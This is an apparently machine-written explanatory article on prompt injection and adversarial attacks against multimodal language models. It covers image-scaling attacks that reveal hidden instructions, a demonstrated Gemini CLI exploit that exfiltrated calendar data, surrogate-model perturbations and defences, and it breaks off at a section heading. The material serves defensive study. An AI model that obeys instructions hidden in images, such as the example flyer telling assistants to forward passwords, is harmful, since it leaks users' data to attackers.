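# How uploads, web pages and retrieval corpora differ in risk as image sources for multimodal LLMs

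## How an image reaches a multimodal model and who can tamper with it

A multimodal model, also called a vision-language model (VLM), is a large language model that takes images as well as text. People use these models to read receipts, describe photographs and answer questions about charts. Companies also use them to build agents, which are programs that process screenshots, click, and call other software to finish a task. The images come from user uploads, web pages, and stored collections that the system searches.

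Someone who can alter one of those images can sometimes alter what the model answers or does. How serious that is depends a good deal on the image's source, which determines who can alter the file, how many people's sessions it reaches, and where a developer can add a check.

### From file to answer

An image's pipeline is everything that happens to it between its source and the model's answer, starting with delivery. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI accepts an image as bytes inside the request, as the ID of a file stored earlier, or as a web address. If a developer passes an address, whoever runs the server at that address at the time of the request controls which image the model receives. The service then decodes the file into a grid of colour values. OpenAI's models do not receive file names or metadata, so instructions written there have no effect on them.

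Preprocessing comes next: resizing, padding, and conversion between formats. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives the exact rule. Claude divides an image into square patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of width $w$ and height $h$ costs

$$\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

patches. Models on the standard tier accept at most 1,568 patches and no side longer than 1,568 pixels. A 1920×1080 screenshot would need 69 × 39 = 2,691. The service therefore shrinks it to 1456×819 and pads the bottom edge to 840, which gives 52 × 30 = 1,560 patches. The model ends up with about 58% of the pixels that a person saw on the screen.

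Resizing rules vary by service. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches, and its gpt-6-astra model shrinks a 2048×2048 image to 1600×1600 at the "high" detail setting but doesn't resize it by default. The rules can also vary by image source within one service. Anthropic silently shrinks an oversized upload but rejects an oversized screenshot returned by its computer-use tools, so the developer's code must resize the screenshot first.

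The vision encoder then turns patches into numbers. In the model that *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes, a 448×448 image becomes 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. After encoding, the model merges each block of four neighbours, which leaves 256 visual tokens. A small adapter network and a linear layer project these into the language model's embedding space, the numerical form that the words of a prompt also take. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement of encoder, projector and language model as typical. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) covers exceptions that have no separate encoder. By default, these models feed in patches through a single linear projection, and they lag furthest behind on reading text and charts.

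Finally, the language model processes the visual tokens and text together and produces an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as send an email.

### No fixed line between content and instruction

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, wrote that last step as a formula:

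$$\theta(x^T, x^I) = \theta_{dec}\big(\theta_{emb}(x^T)\,\|\,\phi_{enc}(x^I)\big)$$

Here $x^T$ is the user's text and $x^I$ is the image. The functions $\theta_{emb}$ and $\phi_{enc}$ turn the text and the image, respectively, into sequences of numbers. The double bar joins the two sequences end to end, and $\theta_{dec}$ predicts the next piece of text from the combined sequence. Nothing in the formula marks one part as instructions and the other as content to examine.

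Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Parameterised queries fixed it by preventing the database engine from ever interpreting a value as an instruction. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models have no equivalent, since inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks there may never be a complete fix.

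Developers instead train models to make the distinction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives images, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. The user can give those instructions authority in their typed message, for example by photographing a worksheet and asking for help with question three. A flat rule against acting on text in images would prevent the model from helping with such requests, so it has to judge each time whether the user wants it to follow the text.

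Training a model on text to put system rules above user requests carries over only partly to requests that arrive as images. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, took 7,192 training examples in which a system message sets a rule and a user request either fits it or breaks it. They made a second version with each request rendered as a picture of black text, and trained two Qwen3-VL models on text, on pictures, or on a mix. One test split a harmful request across image and text. The smaller model complied fully in 27.0% of cases with a safety prompt alone, 11.2% after text training, and 5.4% after mixed training. In a harder version, the model also had to read mirrored writing. Among the cases where it recovered the request, text training raised the rate from 21.6% with the prompt alone to 29.2%, while mixed training lowered it to 8.1%.

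Filters outside the model do not solve this problem either. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) points out that the instruction detectors people use against these attacks check the text input and do not themselves examine the pixels of an accompanying image.

### The user as attacker, the user as victim

Two attacks use this weakness, and they need different defences. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get answers that the model is trained to refuse by asking through an image. In a prompt injection, somebody else has hidden an instruction in content the model reads, and the user is the victim.

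Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, first described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without direct access to a system plants an instruction in content the system will process. They listed web pages that a search would fetch, emails sent to an automated assistant, and text that a user copies and pastes without reading closely, and noted that an image could also carry the instruction. A few months later, Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated injection through images and sounds on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. One of their images made LLaVA talk like Harry Potter for the rest of the conversation by forcing it to write the instruction into its first answer, which stayed in the chat history. These were proofs of concept, and *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes them as examples without systematic evaluation.

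Bagdasaryan and colleagues also noted that isolating a chatbot from the internet does not protect it, because a user can unknowingly give it a tampered image.

A jailbreaker picks the question, sees the answer and can try again, but the provider can suspend their account. An injector usually sees neither the question nor the answer, and may have no account to suspend. Rules that help against one attack can also fail against the other. Sansoterra and colleagues, for example, used their system prompt to tell the model to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. That is sensible when the user is the suspected attacker, but when a stranger made the image, it gives the stranger's instructions the same authority as the user's.

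### Where the image comes from

Uploads are the only source where the user may well be the attacker, though the user may also be innocently passing on a picture from an email or a website. Either way, the image normally reaches a single conversation.

Web images reach a model by two routes. In the first, an agent opens a page during a task and takes a screenshot. Anyone who controls the page, or who can get a picture onto it through an advert or a comment, can plant an image there and swap the file between visits.

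The other route is through training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a crawler that gathers training data from public websites, which is then deduplicated and filtered in other ways. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports a vision encoder trained on roughly 300 million image–text pairs from collections such as LAION-COCO and CC12M, which other teams had assembled from the web. A tampered image that survives into such a dataset acts through the model's weights, so it can affect every user long after the page has gone, even when the question comes with no suspicious image. The effect can also pass from one product to another. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes adopting an existing encoder design and keeping the encoder frozen throughout training, so the encoder retained whatever it had already learned.

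In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a stored collection, called a retrieval corpus, before it answers. A component called the retriever scores the records against the question and passes the best matches to the model. Only people who can add records can tamper with the corpus, which might mean a few employees or every customer who can post a product photo. A poisoned image stays in the corpus and reaches the model when a question matches it.

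An image can move from one source to another. A picture from a web page becomes an upload when someone saves it and uploads it to a model, and uploads become a retrieval corpus when a company keeps them for retrieval.

### What the attacker puts in the picture

The simplest payload is readable text, in plain view or blended into the scene. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026) blended instructions into ordinary photographs without access to the target model's internals. GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, followed the instructions in up to 64% of cases. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried this approach on LLaVA and PandaGPT in 2023 and failed, but they expected it to work on models trained to read text in images, as current ones are.

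Some text becomes legible only after an image is resized. The attacker chooses pixels that look unremarkable at full size, but shrinking the image blends neighbouring pixels into letters, so a person who inspects the original file won't see the text.

An adversarial perturbation needs no letters at all. The attacker uses optimisation to search for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that brings the model's output as close as possible to a chosen text $y^*$:

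$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(\theta(x^T,\, x^I+\delta),\, y^*\big)$$

where $L$ measures the distance between the two. The search normally requires a model whose weights the attacker can inspect, though that need not be the target. As *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* notes of its own version, it works whether or not the target can read. The types also mix: Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined a faint text overlay with an optimised perturbation to reach closed models.

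The last type is a false but natural-looking picture, such as a photograph of a medicine box with an edited dose. The model reads the picture correctly but gives a wrong answer because the information in it is false. The picture contains no instructions or unusual pixel patterns, so a detector that looks for hidden commands will miss it.

### Threat level

Four questions together define how dangerous an image source is:

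1. Who can place the image?
2. How many users does it reach?
3. How likely is it to work?
4. What can the system do if it works?

Researchers answer the third question with an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate can depend heavily on which of these they count. Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts on each of 14 computer-use scenarios against Claude Opus 5. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, so the rate by scenario was 1 in 14, or 7%. Allowing retries can also raise the rate. On the split-request test, the larger untrained model in Sansoterra and colleagues' study complied 13.2% of the time on a single try and 38.6% when any one of three tries counted.

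An attack's measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with one answer in each pair to a clean image and the other to the same image with a perturbation. The perturbation changed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, but any trace of the attacker's intended content appeared in only 0.756%, and in two pairs it appeared word for word or nearly so. Counting every changed answer as a success would therefore give a rate about ninety times higher than counting only answers with some trace of the intended content.

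### One image, two systems

A flyer for a trade fair could have a faint line of text along the bottom telling any AI assistant to find messages that contain passwords and forward them to an outside address.

Someone saves the flyer, uploads it to a chatbot that has no tools, and asks when the fair opens. Even if the model follows the instructions in the image, it can't search a mailbox or send anything. A different payload could make it give a wrong date or a link to a scam page. Such a link becomes clickable inside an interface the user trusts, as Liu and Lao note, but the user still has to click it.

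Now the attacker emails the flyer to people whose assistants can read and send mail. Nobody has to upload it, because the agent opens the message while summarising the inbox. If the agent obeys the flyer, the attacker has the passwords before the user reads the summary. Greshake and colleagues warned that such an assistant might also forward the payload to its user's contacts, like a computer worm. David C suggests judging the impact as though the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. By that measure, the agent exposes the whole mailbox, while the chatbot exposes nothing because it has no tools.

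The success rate could be the same in both cases. Anthropic put the chance of a single attempt succeeding against Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% on a benchmark of indirect injections that covers coding, tool use and computer use. If that rate applied to the flyer, sending it to 100,000 inboxes would cause about 200 leaks on average. That average probably makes the defender's position look better than it is, because successes cluster, as they did in the computer-use test. One image sent to many copies of the same model in similar situations is likely either to fail almost everywhere or to work in many inboxes at once.

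## What resizing and compression do to a hidden instruction

The faint line of text on the trade-fair flyer works only if the model can still read it after preprocessing. Resizing can blur such a line away, but it can also turn an image in which a person sees no text into one that the model reads as an instruction. The outcome depends on resampling, the rule software uses to compute the pixels of the smaller image from those of the larger one.

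### How software shrinks an image

Most software shrinks an image in one direction and then the other, so a single row of pixels is enough to show the method. To shrink a row of $n$ pixels to $n'$, the software works with the ratio $\beta = n/n'$. For output pixel number $p$ it goes to position $p\beta$ in the original row, places a weighting function called a kernel over the pixels around that position, and adds up their weighted values. In the notation of Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, slightly simplified, this is

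$$d_p = \sum_u w(p\beta - u)\, s_u$$

where $s_u$ is the brightness of original pixel $u$, $w$ is the kernel and $d_p$ is the result. The common algorithms differ in the kernel:

- Nearest neighbour copies the one pixel closest to the position.
- Bilinear uses the two closest pixels in each direction, four in all, and gives the closer ones more weight.
- Bicubic uses four pixels in each direction, 16 in all, with weights from a cubic curve.
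- Area averaging takes the plain mean of all the pixels that the output pixel replaces.

Shrinking a 2048×2048 image to 512×512 gives $\beta = 4$, so each output pixel replaces a block of 16. Nearest neighbour keeps one pixel per block. Anyone who sets those 262,144 pixels, 6.25% of the total, controls the whole output, and the rest of the original image can show something else.

Suppose all 16 pixels in a block are dark, at 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker wants the output pixel to be 200. With nearest neighbour, the attacker only has to change one pixel. With area averaging, each pixel has a weight of 1/16, so turning one pure white would raise the average by only about 13. The attacker would have to turn 12 of the 16 pixels white, and anyone looking at the original would notice.

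The other two algorithms fall in between. If the sampling position lies midway between pixels, bilinear averages the middle four of the 16 and ignores the rest. Bicubic uses all 16, but its common form gives the middle four a weight of about 0.32 each and the outer twelve weights close to zero, most of them slightly negative. Brightening the middle four by about 126 would be enough.

Quiring and colleagues put an upper limit on the share $r$ of pixels that affect the output:

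$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the width of the kernel in pixels, and $h$ and $v$ mean horizontal and vertical. The developer's software fixes $\sigma$, but the attacker can raise $\beta$ by sending a larger image. At 8192×8192, bicubic scaling with a fixed kernel width of four uses at most 6.25% of the pixels, the same share as nearest neighbour in the example above.

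Signal processing has a name for what happens to the skipped detail: aliasing. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples must come at least twice as often as the fastest variation in a signal, or different signals will produce identical samples. Fine stripes on a shirt turn into broad false bands on video for this reason. A scaling attack makes the false pattern a chosen one. The attacker has a source image $S$ that people should see and a target $T$ that the model should see, and looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that satisfies

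$$\lVert \text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

so that no pixel of the shrunken image differs from the target by more than $\epsilon$. Nothing in this problem refers to the model. The attacker only needs to know the resampling algorithm and the output size.

### From image classifiers to a stolen calendar

In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack and used it to fool image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though those companies hid their resize settings. A year later, Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to the kernels. They read the source code of three popular libraries and found that OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the kernel width fixed for nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic, however large the image. Pillow widened the kernel in proportion to $\beta$ for every method except nearest neighbour,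 so those methods skipped no pixels.

The researchers showed attack images to 36 participants and asked which objects they could see. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most attacks once the scaling ratio passed 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic versions, they always saw the hidden picture. Two programs set to "bicubic" can therefore carry very different risks. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) adds that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect behave like nearest neighbour at some whole-number ratios. At a ratio of 3, for example, the sampling position can land exactly on a pixel, which then gets all the weight.

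The first of the 2020 paper's two remedies is area averaging. The researchers designed new attacks against it. These always produced the target picture, but in most cases they changed around half of the pixels and largely overwrote the source.

The second remedy is a filter that runs before a vulnerable algorithm. It replaces each pixel the algorithm will sample with the median of the surrounding window, excluding the other pixels to be sampled. An attacker would have to alter about half of a window to control its median. The filter stopped every attack in the test and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6% of cases. When attackers adapted to it, changing even 20% of the pixels left obvious traces.

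*Decamouflage* (2020) objects that this reconstruction degrades the image. The classifier gave its usual answer on about 99% of harmless photographs, which suggests little damage, but it only had to name an object. At a ratio of 4, the median is taken over an 8×8 window, which could easily erase the thin strokes of small print that a multimodal model needs to read receipts.

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the work, Konrad Rieck, who co-wrote the paper, said, "So far, no cases of attack have been reported." A hidden picture could do little more to a classifier than change a label from cat to dog, but a multimodal model reads text, so the picture can contain a written instruction.

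*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The researchers connected the agent to Zapier, a service that can act in a user's other apps, and kept the connection's default configuration, which approves every tool call without asking. The user uploads an image that looks harmless. When the system shrinks the image, a hidden instruction appears, but the tool shows no preview, so the user doesn't see it. The instruction makes the agent send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The theft depended on the automatic approval as much as on the hidden text, since a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to refuse.

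Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers. Vertex AI Studio displays the full-size image but sends the model the shrunken one, so a user who checks the preview is looking at the wrong image. The firm published no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible in real products but not how reliably it works.

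The firm released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that makes such images, along with the post. For bicubic shrinking, the tool takes a picture with large dark areas and alters the pixels there that the algorithm weights most heavily. In the shrunken version, the background turns red and the letters stay black, with far more contrast than in the original. The researchers first had to send each product test patterns to work out which resizing algorithm and library it used.

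This attack is hard to hide when the image is only slightly reduced. OpenAI's resize from 2048×2048 to 1600×1600, for example, shrinks each side by a factor of only 1.28. Even nearest-neighbour sampling would keep 61% of the pixels, too many to alter unnoticed. The risk is greatest where a service accepts images several times larger than the model's limit.

### Text that area averaging brings out

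Area averaging blocks the attack on skipped pixels, but text can also be hidden in the broad light and dark shapes of a scene. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made such images with an image generator, using an added network to make textured scenes, such as dense foliage or woven cloth, follow the shapes of printed words. At full size, the leaves or threads break up the letters. When the image is shrunk, the fine texture averages out and the letters become legible.

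The researchers generated 5,000 candidate images, kept the 3,269 whose text an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, could read at 64×64 but not at 512×512, and trained the generator further on those. For the final test, they combined 30 instructions with 10 scenes and finalized the resulting 300 images before trying them on any target model.

An attack succeeded if a model, asked to describe the image and any text in it, missed the instruction at 512×512 but recovered it at 64×64. This happened in 60.33% of cases for GPT-4o, 57.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.33% for Gemini-3-Flash, an average of 58.75%. These figures don't measure whether a model obeys the instruction after reading it.

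As the smaller version grew, the rate fell to 17.68% at 128×128, 6.85% at 224×224 and 5.60% at 336×336. A 64×64 image is very small for a current model. Under Anthropic's rule of 28-pixel patches, it would fill nine patches, while the standard tier allows 1,568. The attack therefore matters most for pipelines that feed a model thumbnails or heavily reduced previews, and much less for a chatbot that receives an ordinary upload near its full size.

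Zhao and colleagues then put the images on web pages and let two agents navigate them. Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs, against 37.33% with baseline images, and GPT-4o did so in 30.33%, against 12.67%. Gemini-3-Flash took harmful actions in only 4.00% of runs and GPT-4o in 3.67%, against 2.33% and 1.67% with baseline images, so the hidden text accounts for about two percentage points. That is still a lot for an agent with access to a mailbox, but these results show that how often an agent reads a hidden instruction is a poor predictor of how often it causes harm.

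*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a higher success rate for scaling attacks, 84.5%, against 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt. Both figures appear in the abstract but not in the results tables, which list 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another. The tests used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20 images. The attack adjusted each image after every reply from the model, for up to 50 rounds, whereas Zhao and colleagues gave their attack no feedback from its targets.

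The two studies also define success differently. Chameleon counts a trial as successful when the model's classification or decision changes in the attacker's favour. Zeeshan and Satti report no control in which the model was given the same image at full size, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from scaling. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Successful attacks with the first search method took 23.4 rounds on average, and each round includes a query to the model, yet the paper reports only 12.47 queries per trial. Chameleon is better treated as a proof of concept, and its success rate should not be compared with 58.75%.

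### Comparing several sizes

Zhao and colleagues found that filters that remove fine detail did little against the attack, as expected if broad shapes carry the text. They tested a separate set of 100 images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a different judge, so these rates are not comparable with the 58.75%. The attack succeeded on 68% of images without a defence, 67% after any one of area averaging, a 3×3 median filter or a Gaussian blur, and 69% after JPEG compression followed by area averaging. Masking random parts of the image and taking a majority vote over five copies left the rate at 68%.

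JPEG represents each 8×8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds off the strength of each. At usual settings it rounds the fine patterns hardest, so faint detail disappears but broad shapes, including the letters of the instruction, survive.

The researchers' own defence, ScaleGuard, checks whether the text in an image changes with size, since the attack depends on that change. It gets a transcript of any text in ten views of the image. One is the 512-pixel version, and the other nine come from shrinking it to 256, 128 and 64 pixels, each with area averaging, bicubic and Lanczos, a relative of bicubic with a wider kernel. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones.

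Zhao and colleagues set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, then tested it on 70 of each. It rejected 28 attack images, and the number of successful attacks fell from 43 to 17 (61.4% to 24.3%). Next they gave the attacker access to the finished detector and one round of retraining on images that had slipped past it. On 40 new attack images, ScaleGuard reduced successful attacks from 17 to 6 (42.5% to 15.0%). The retraining made images harder to catch but also less effective. This was a mild test, because a determined attacker would run more than one round.

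ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images. With a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be about 4%, or 40,000 wrong rejections per million harmless images. The clean images were textured scenes matched to the attack images. But real uploads include photographs of mosaics, halftone posters and distant signs, where legitimate text may well become easier to read when the image is shrunk.

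Under a stricter judge, which required an exact match with the hidden instruction, the success rate was much lower to begin with, and ScaleGuard still reduced it, from 15.7% to 5.7%. The starting rate therefore depends heavily on the judge. Zhao and colleagues did not test ScaleGuard on images of the Trail of Bits kind, in which the text appears only at a particular ratio and with a particular kernel, and its nine fixed probes could miss that text.

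### Where adversarial perturbations differ

An adversarial perturbation spreads small, precisely computed changes over many pixels, which filters can disrupt to a degree that varies by attack. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used open surrogate models to build perturbations that make closed models describe a different scene, such as a dog instead of a panda. When they passed 50 of these images through common filters, JPEG compression and resizing made almost no difference, but averaging neighbouring pixels removed over a third of the successes. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports a weaker attack that JPEG compression clearly affected.

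| Attack and target | No filter | After JPEG | After the best filter tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden by scale, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Zhao and colleagues) | 68% | 69% (with area averaging) | 67% (blur, median or area averaging) |
| Perturbation, GPT-5 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | 94% | 90–96% | 56% (pixel averaging) |
| Perturbation, average over several models (*Grounding-Driven Attack*) | 43.25% | 29.39% | 25.83% (diffusion purification) |

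Blurring can work even better. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a light Gaussian blur cut the success rates of two strong attacks to below 10% on GPT-5.4, though both remained more effective on other models. Very small perturbations are also easier to remove. *PDA* (2026) tested white-box attacks that changed each colour value by at most 2 on the 255-point scale, compared with the 16 that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy allowed. JPEG compression raised the models' accuracy under these attacks by 26 and 23 percentage points on two benchmarks.

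All these filters are public, and an attacker can include them in the optimisation. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with an attacker who has already tampered with the network that links the vision encoder to the language model, and who uses a perturbed image to trigger the hidden behaviour. JPEG compression and all but the lightest blur cut the attack success rate to zero. When the attacker computed the perturbation through the same filter, the rate recovered to 82.5–93.0% for JPEG and 97.0–98.0% for blur.

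Random resizing varies an image's size and padding slightly each time, which is meant to stop an attacker from fitting the pixels to one exact grid. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests it among other defences because it can disrupt perturbations while largely preserving an image's meaning. But an attacker can apply the same random resizing while building the image, and keep only changes that work on average across many sizes.

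Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested diffusion purification on images built to survive random rescaling, compression, noise and blur. Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to reconstruct a clean picture. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B had to choose a named product on a web-shop page with five photos, one of which the attacker had visibly altered while leaving the product recognisable. With purification, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 pages. Among simple filters that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than purification did, the best reached 40.0%.

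When the attacker knew the defence, the agent's accuracy fell to 8.3% with JPEG compression and to 57.5% with the purifier. With stronger noise, the purifier limited the fall to 80.8%, but it reduced accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 percentage points instead of 3.0. Lin and colleagues treat the purifier's figures as upper limits, since a better attack may exist.

Purification can also make text harder for the agent to read. Existing purifiers first shrink the image to 256×256, the size their diffusion model expects, which lowered the agent's score on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Running the purifier on overlapping tiles at full size reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but that result combines 20 runs at 1.41 seconds each, or about 28 seconds per image. A web-shop page needed four runs and about four seconds. Either delay would be acceptable in an overnight check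 of a stored collection but too long for an agent that takes a screenshot at every step.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether purification removes text hidden by scale, but it seems unlikely to. Lin and colleagues found that most of a broad, smooth perturbation remained on the attacked photo after purification, and scaled text is also broad and smooth. Any filter strong enough to destroy such letters would probably also destroy the lettering on a shop sign. A defender can remove a perturbation and keep most of what the user needs, but hidden text looks like the text the user needs.

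### Refusing large images instead of shrinking them

Trail of Bits recommends dropping the resize step and limiting the dimensions of uploads. The case for this is strong against attacks that depend on scaling, because the model then receives the same image the user sees. The developer doesn't have to know how a library implements bicubic interpolation or guess which algorithm an attacker will target. The rule would also stop most of Zhao and colleagues' images, because models usually failed to read the text in them at full size. It would not stop text that is legible from the start, or perturbations built for the size that the model accepts.

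The main objection is that a limit near 1,568 pixels would reject most photos people take, since a typical phone photo is about 4,000 pixels wide. App developers would respond by shrinking photos on the phone before sending them. That is still an improvement if the app uses area averaging and shows the user the shrunken version, because the user then sees the model's actual input. Shrinking the photo out of sight with a fixed-width kernel would be no improvement. The same applies to the code that developers write to fit screenshots within Anthropic's computer-use limit.

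A service can also accept large images at full size and pay for the extra patches. By default, gpt-6-astra does not resize images, so a 2048×2048 image takes 4,096 patches, 64% more than the 2,500 at the "high" setting.

The recommendation suits uploads best, because the developer controls how images enter the system and a user is present to look at a preview. On the web, the browser has usually shrunk a picture to fit the page before the agent takes its screenshot, so limiting the screenshot's dimensions doesn't prevent the shrinking. The page's author also chooses the displayed size. A person looking at the same page would see the same shrunken picture, including the hidden text, but agents often work with nobody watching.

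Developers can run checks that need more computation on stored collections, since they can examine each image once, when it enters. The altered pixels in an Anamorpher-style image sit at regular intervals, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. Quiring and colleagues' 2023 detectors either look for these peaks or compare the sampled pixels with their neighbours. They caught 99–100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When the attacker changed only a small area, the frequency method caught 90% and the pixel comparison at least 75%. Attackers who knew the detectors could defeat the frequency method but not the pixel comparison, so the researchers advise running both. The scan has to cover every size the pipeline might later shrink the image to. ScaleGuard's ten views per image are also more practical here, because the system processes them once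 per stored image instead of once per upload or screenshot.

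## What the attacker knows about the pipeline

Attackers often prepare an image without knowing how the software will process it, what the user will ask, or whether a filter will catch it. Some of these unknowns protect a system much better than others.

### Five kinds of knowledge

An attacker may know any of the following:

- The model's weights, which let the attacker calculate how each pixel affects the output.
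- The preprocessing settings, such as the resampling method, the target size and the patch size.
- The user's question, which determines what a useful wrong answer would look like.
- Feedback from earlier attempts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate attackers who see only a model's final text from those who also see the probabilities behind it. Probabilities help more, because they can show that a failed attempt came close.
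- The defence in place, such as a detector or a warning in the system prompt.

Access to the weights depends on the product, not the image source. Anyone can download an open model, but almost nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed one. The other four items vary by source. Uploads need two columns because the user may be the attacker or just passing on a stranger's picture.

| | Attacker's own upload | Stranger's picture that a user uploads | Web page | Retrieval corpus |
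|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Documentation and tests | Documentation, but an app may resize the picture first | Partly; browser scaling varies | Partly; the operator may store reduced copies |
| Question | The attacker writes it | Unknown, though the picture suggests it | Unknown, though the page's topic narrows it | Unknown, but the attacker must guess it well enough for the retriever to pick the image |
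| Feedback | Every answer | Usually none | Some, from server logs and the agent's clicks | Only if the attacker can also query the system |
| Defence | Refusals give hints | Rehearsal gives hints | Rehearsal gives hints | Usually unknown for an internal system |

Attackers can fill many of the gaps in their knowledge by testing images beforehand. Someone who wants to mislead other people's assistants can open an account with the same public product, upload versions of the picture, ask likely questions and keep the version that works. Outsiders can't test a company's internal assistant this way, although they can often guess which commercial model it runs on.

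### Building the image on another model

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can use open models as stand-ins, or surrogates, and hope that the finished image transfers to the target. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, start with a harmless photo $x$ and a second picture $x_{tar}$ that shows what the model should perceive instead. They run both through $M$ open vision encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and search for a small change $\delta$ that brings the two encodings together in all of them:

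$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{tar})\big)$$

Here $D_m$ measures the distance between the encodings in encoder $m$, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any colour value. The optimiser repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly and measures the distances again, without ever contacting the target. The formula contains no text, so this attack makes a model describe the wrong scene rather than follow a command.

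Attacks transfer between models because separately trained encoders often represent the same pictures as similar. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how two versions of CLIP, a widely used open encoder, arranged 1,000 image–caption pairs with how the encoders inside LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5 arranged them. Some pairs of late layers resembled each other more closely than the final layers did, so the researchers aimed their attack at several late layers at once.

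With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, the attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for an earlier method using the same surrogates. The choice of layers explains only part of the gain. On six of the models, the earlier method succeeded on 39.7% of images and the full attack on 81.4%. A version that kept the earlier method's layers but rewarded perturbations that work equally well on every surrogate reached 59.8%. This supports the idea that a perturbation transfers when it exploits what the encoders have in common.

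*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) gives a rougher measure of the same effect, using perturbations that make shopping agents exceed price limits. They succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on a close relative of it and 39% on InternViT, which has a different design. Against GPT-4o, perturbations made with one surrogate succeeded 13–16% of the time, compared with 41% for two surrogates and 45% for four. These rounded, preliminary results suggest that a second surrogate helps a great deal and further ones add little.

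An attacker's own model resembles the target most closely when both use the same encoder. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models using only their vision encoders, which hold between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. When the goal was any wrong description, at least 93% of attacks succeeded on every model. Attacks that tried to make the model describe a particular unrelated picture succeeded much less often, with a rate that reached 47% on Granite-Vision but was only around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. They did not test closed products. But if a company adopts a public encoder and keeps it frozen, as *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes, attackers know that part of the model exactly, even if the rest is secret.

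### How well transfer works on recent models

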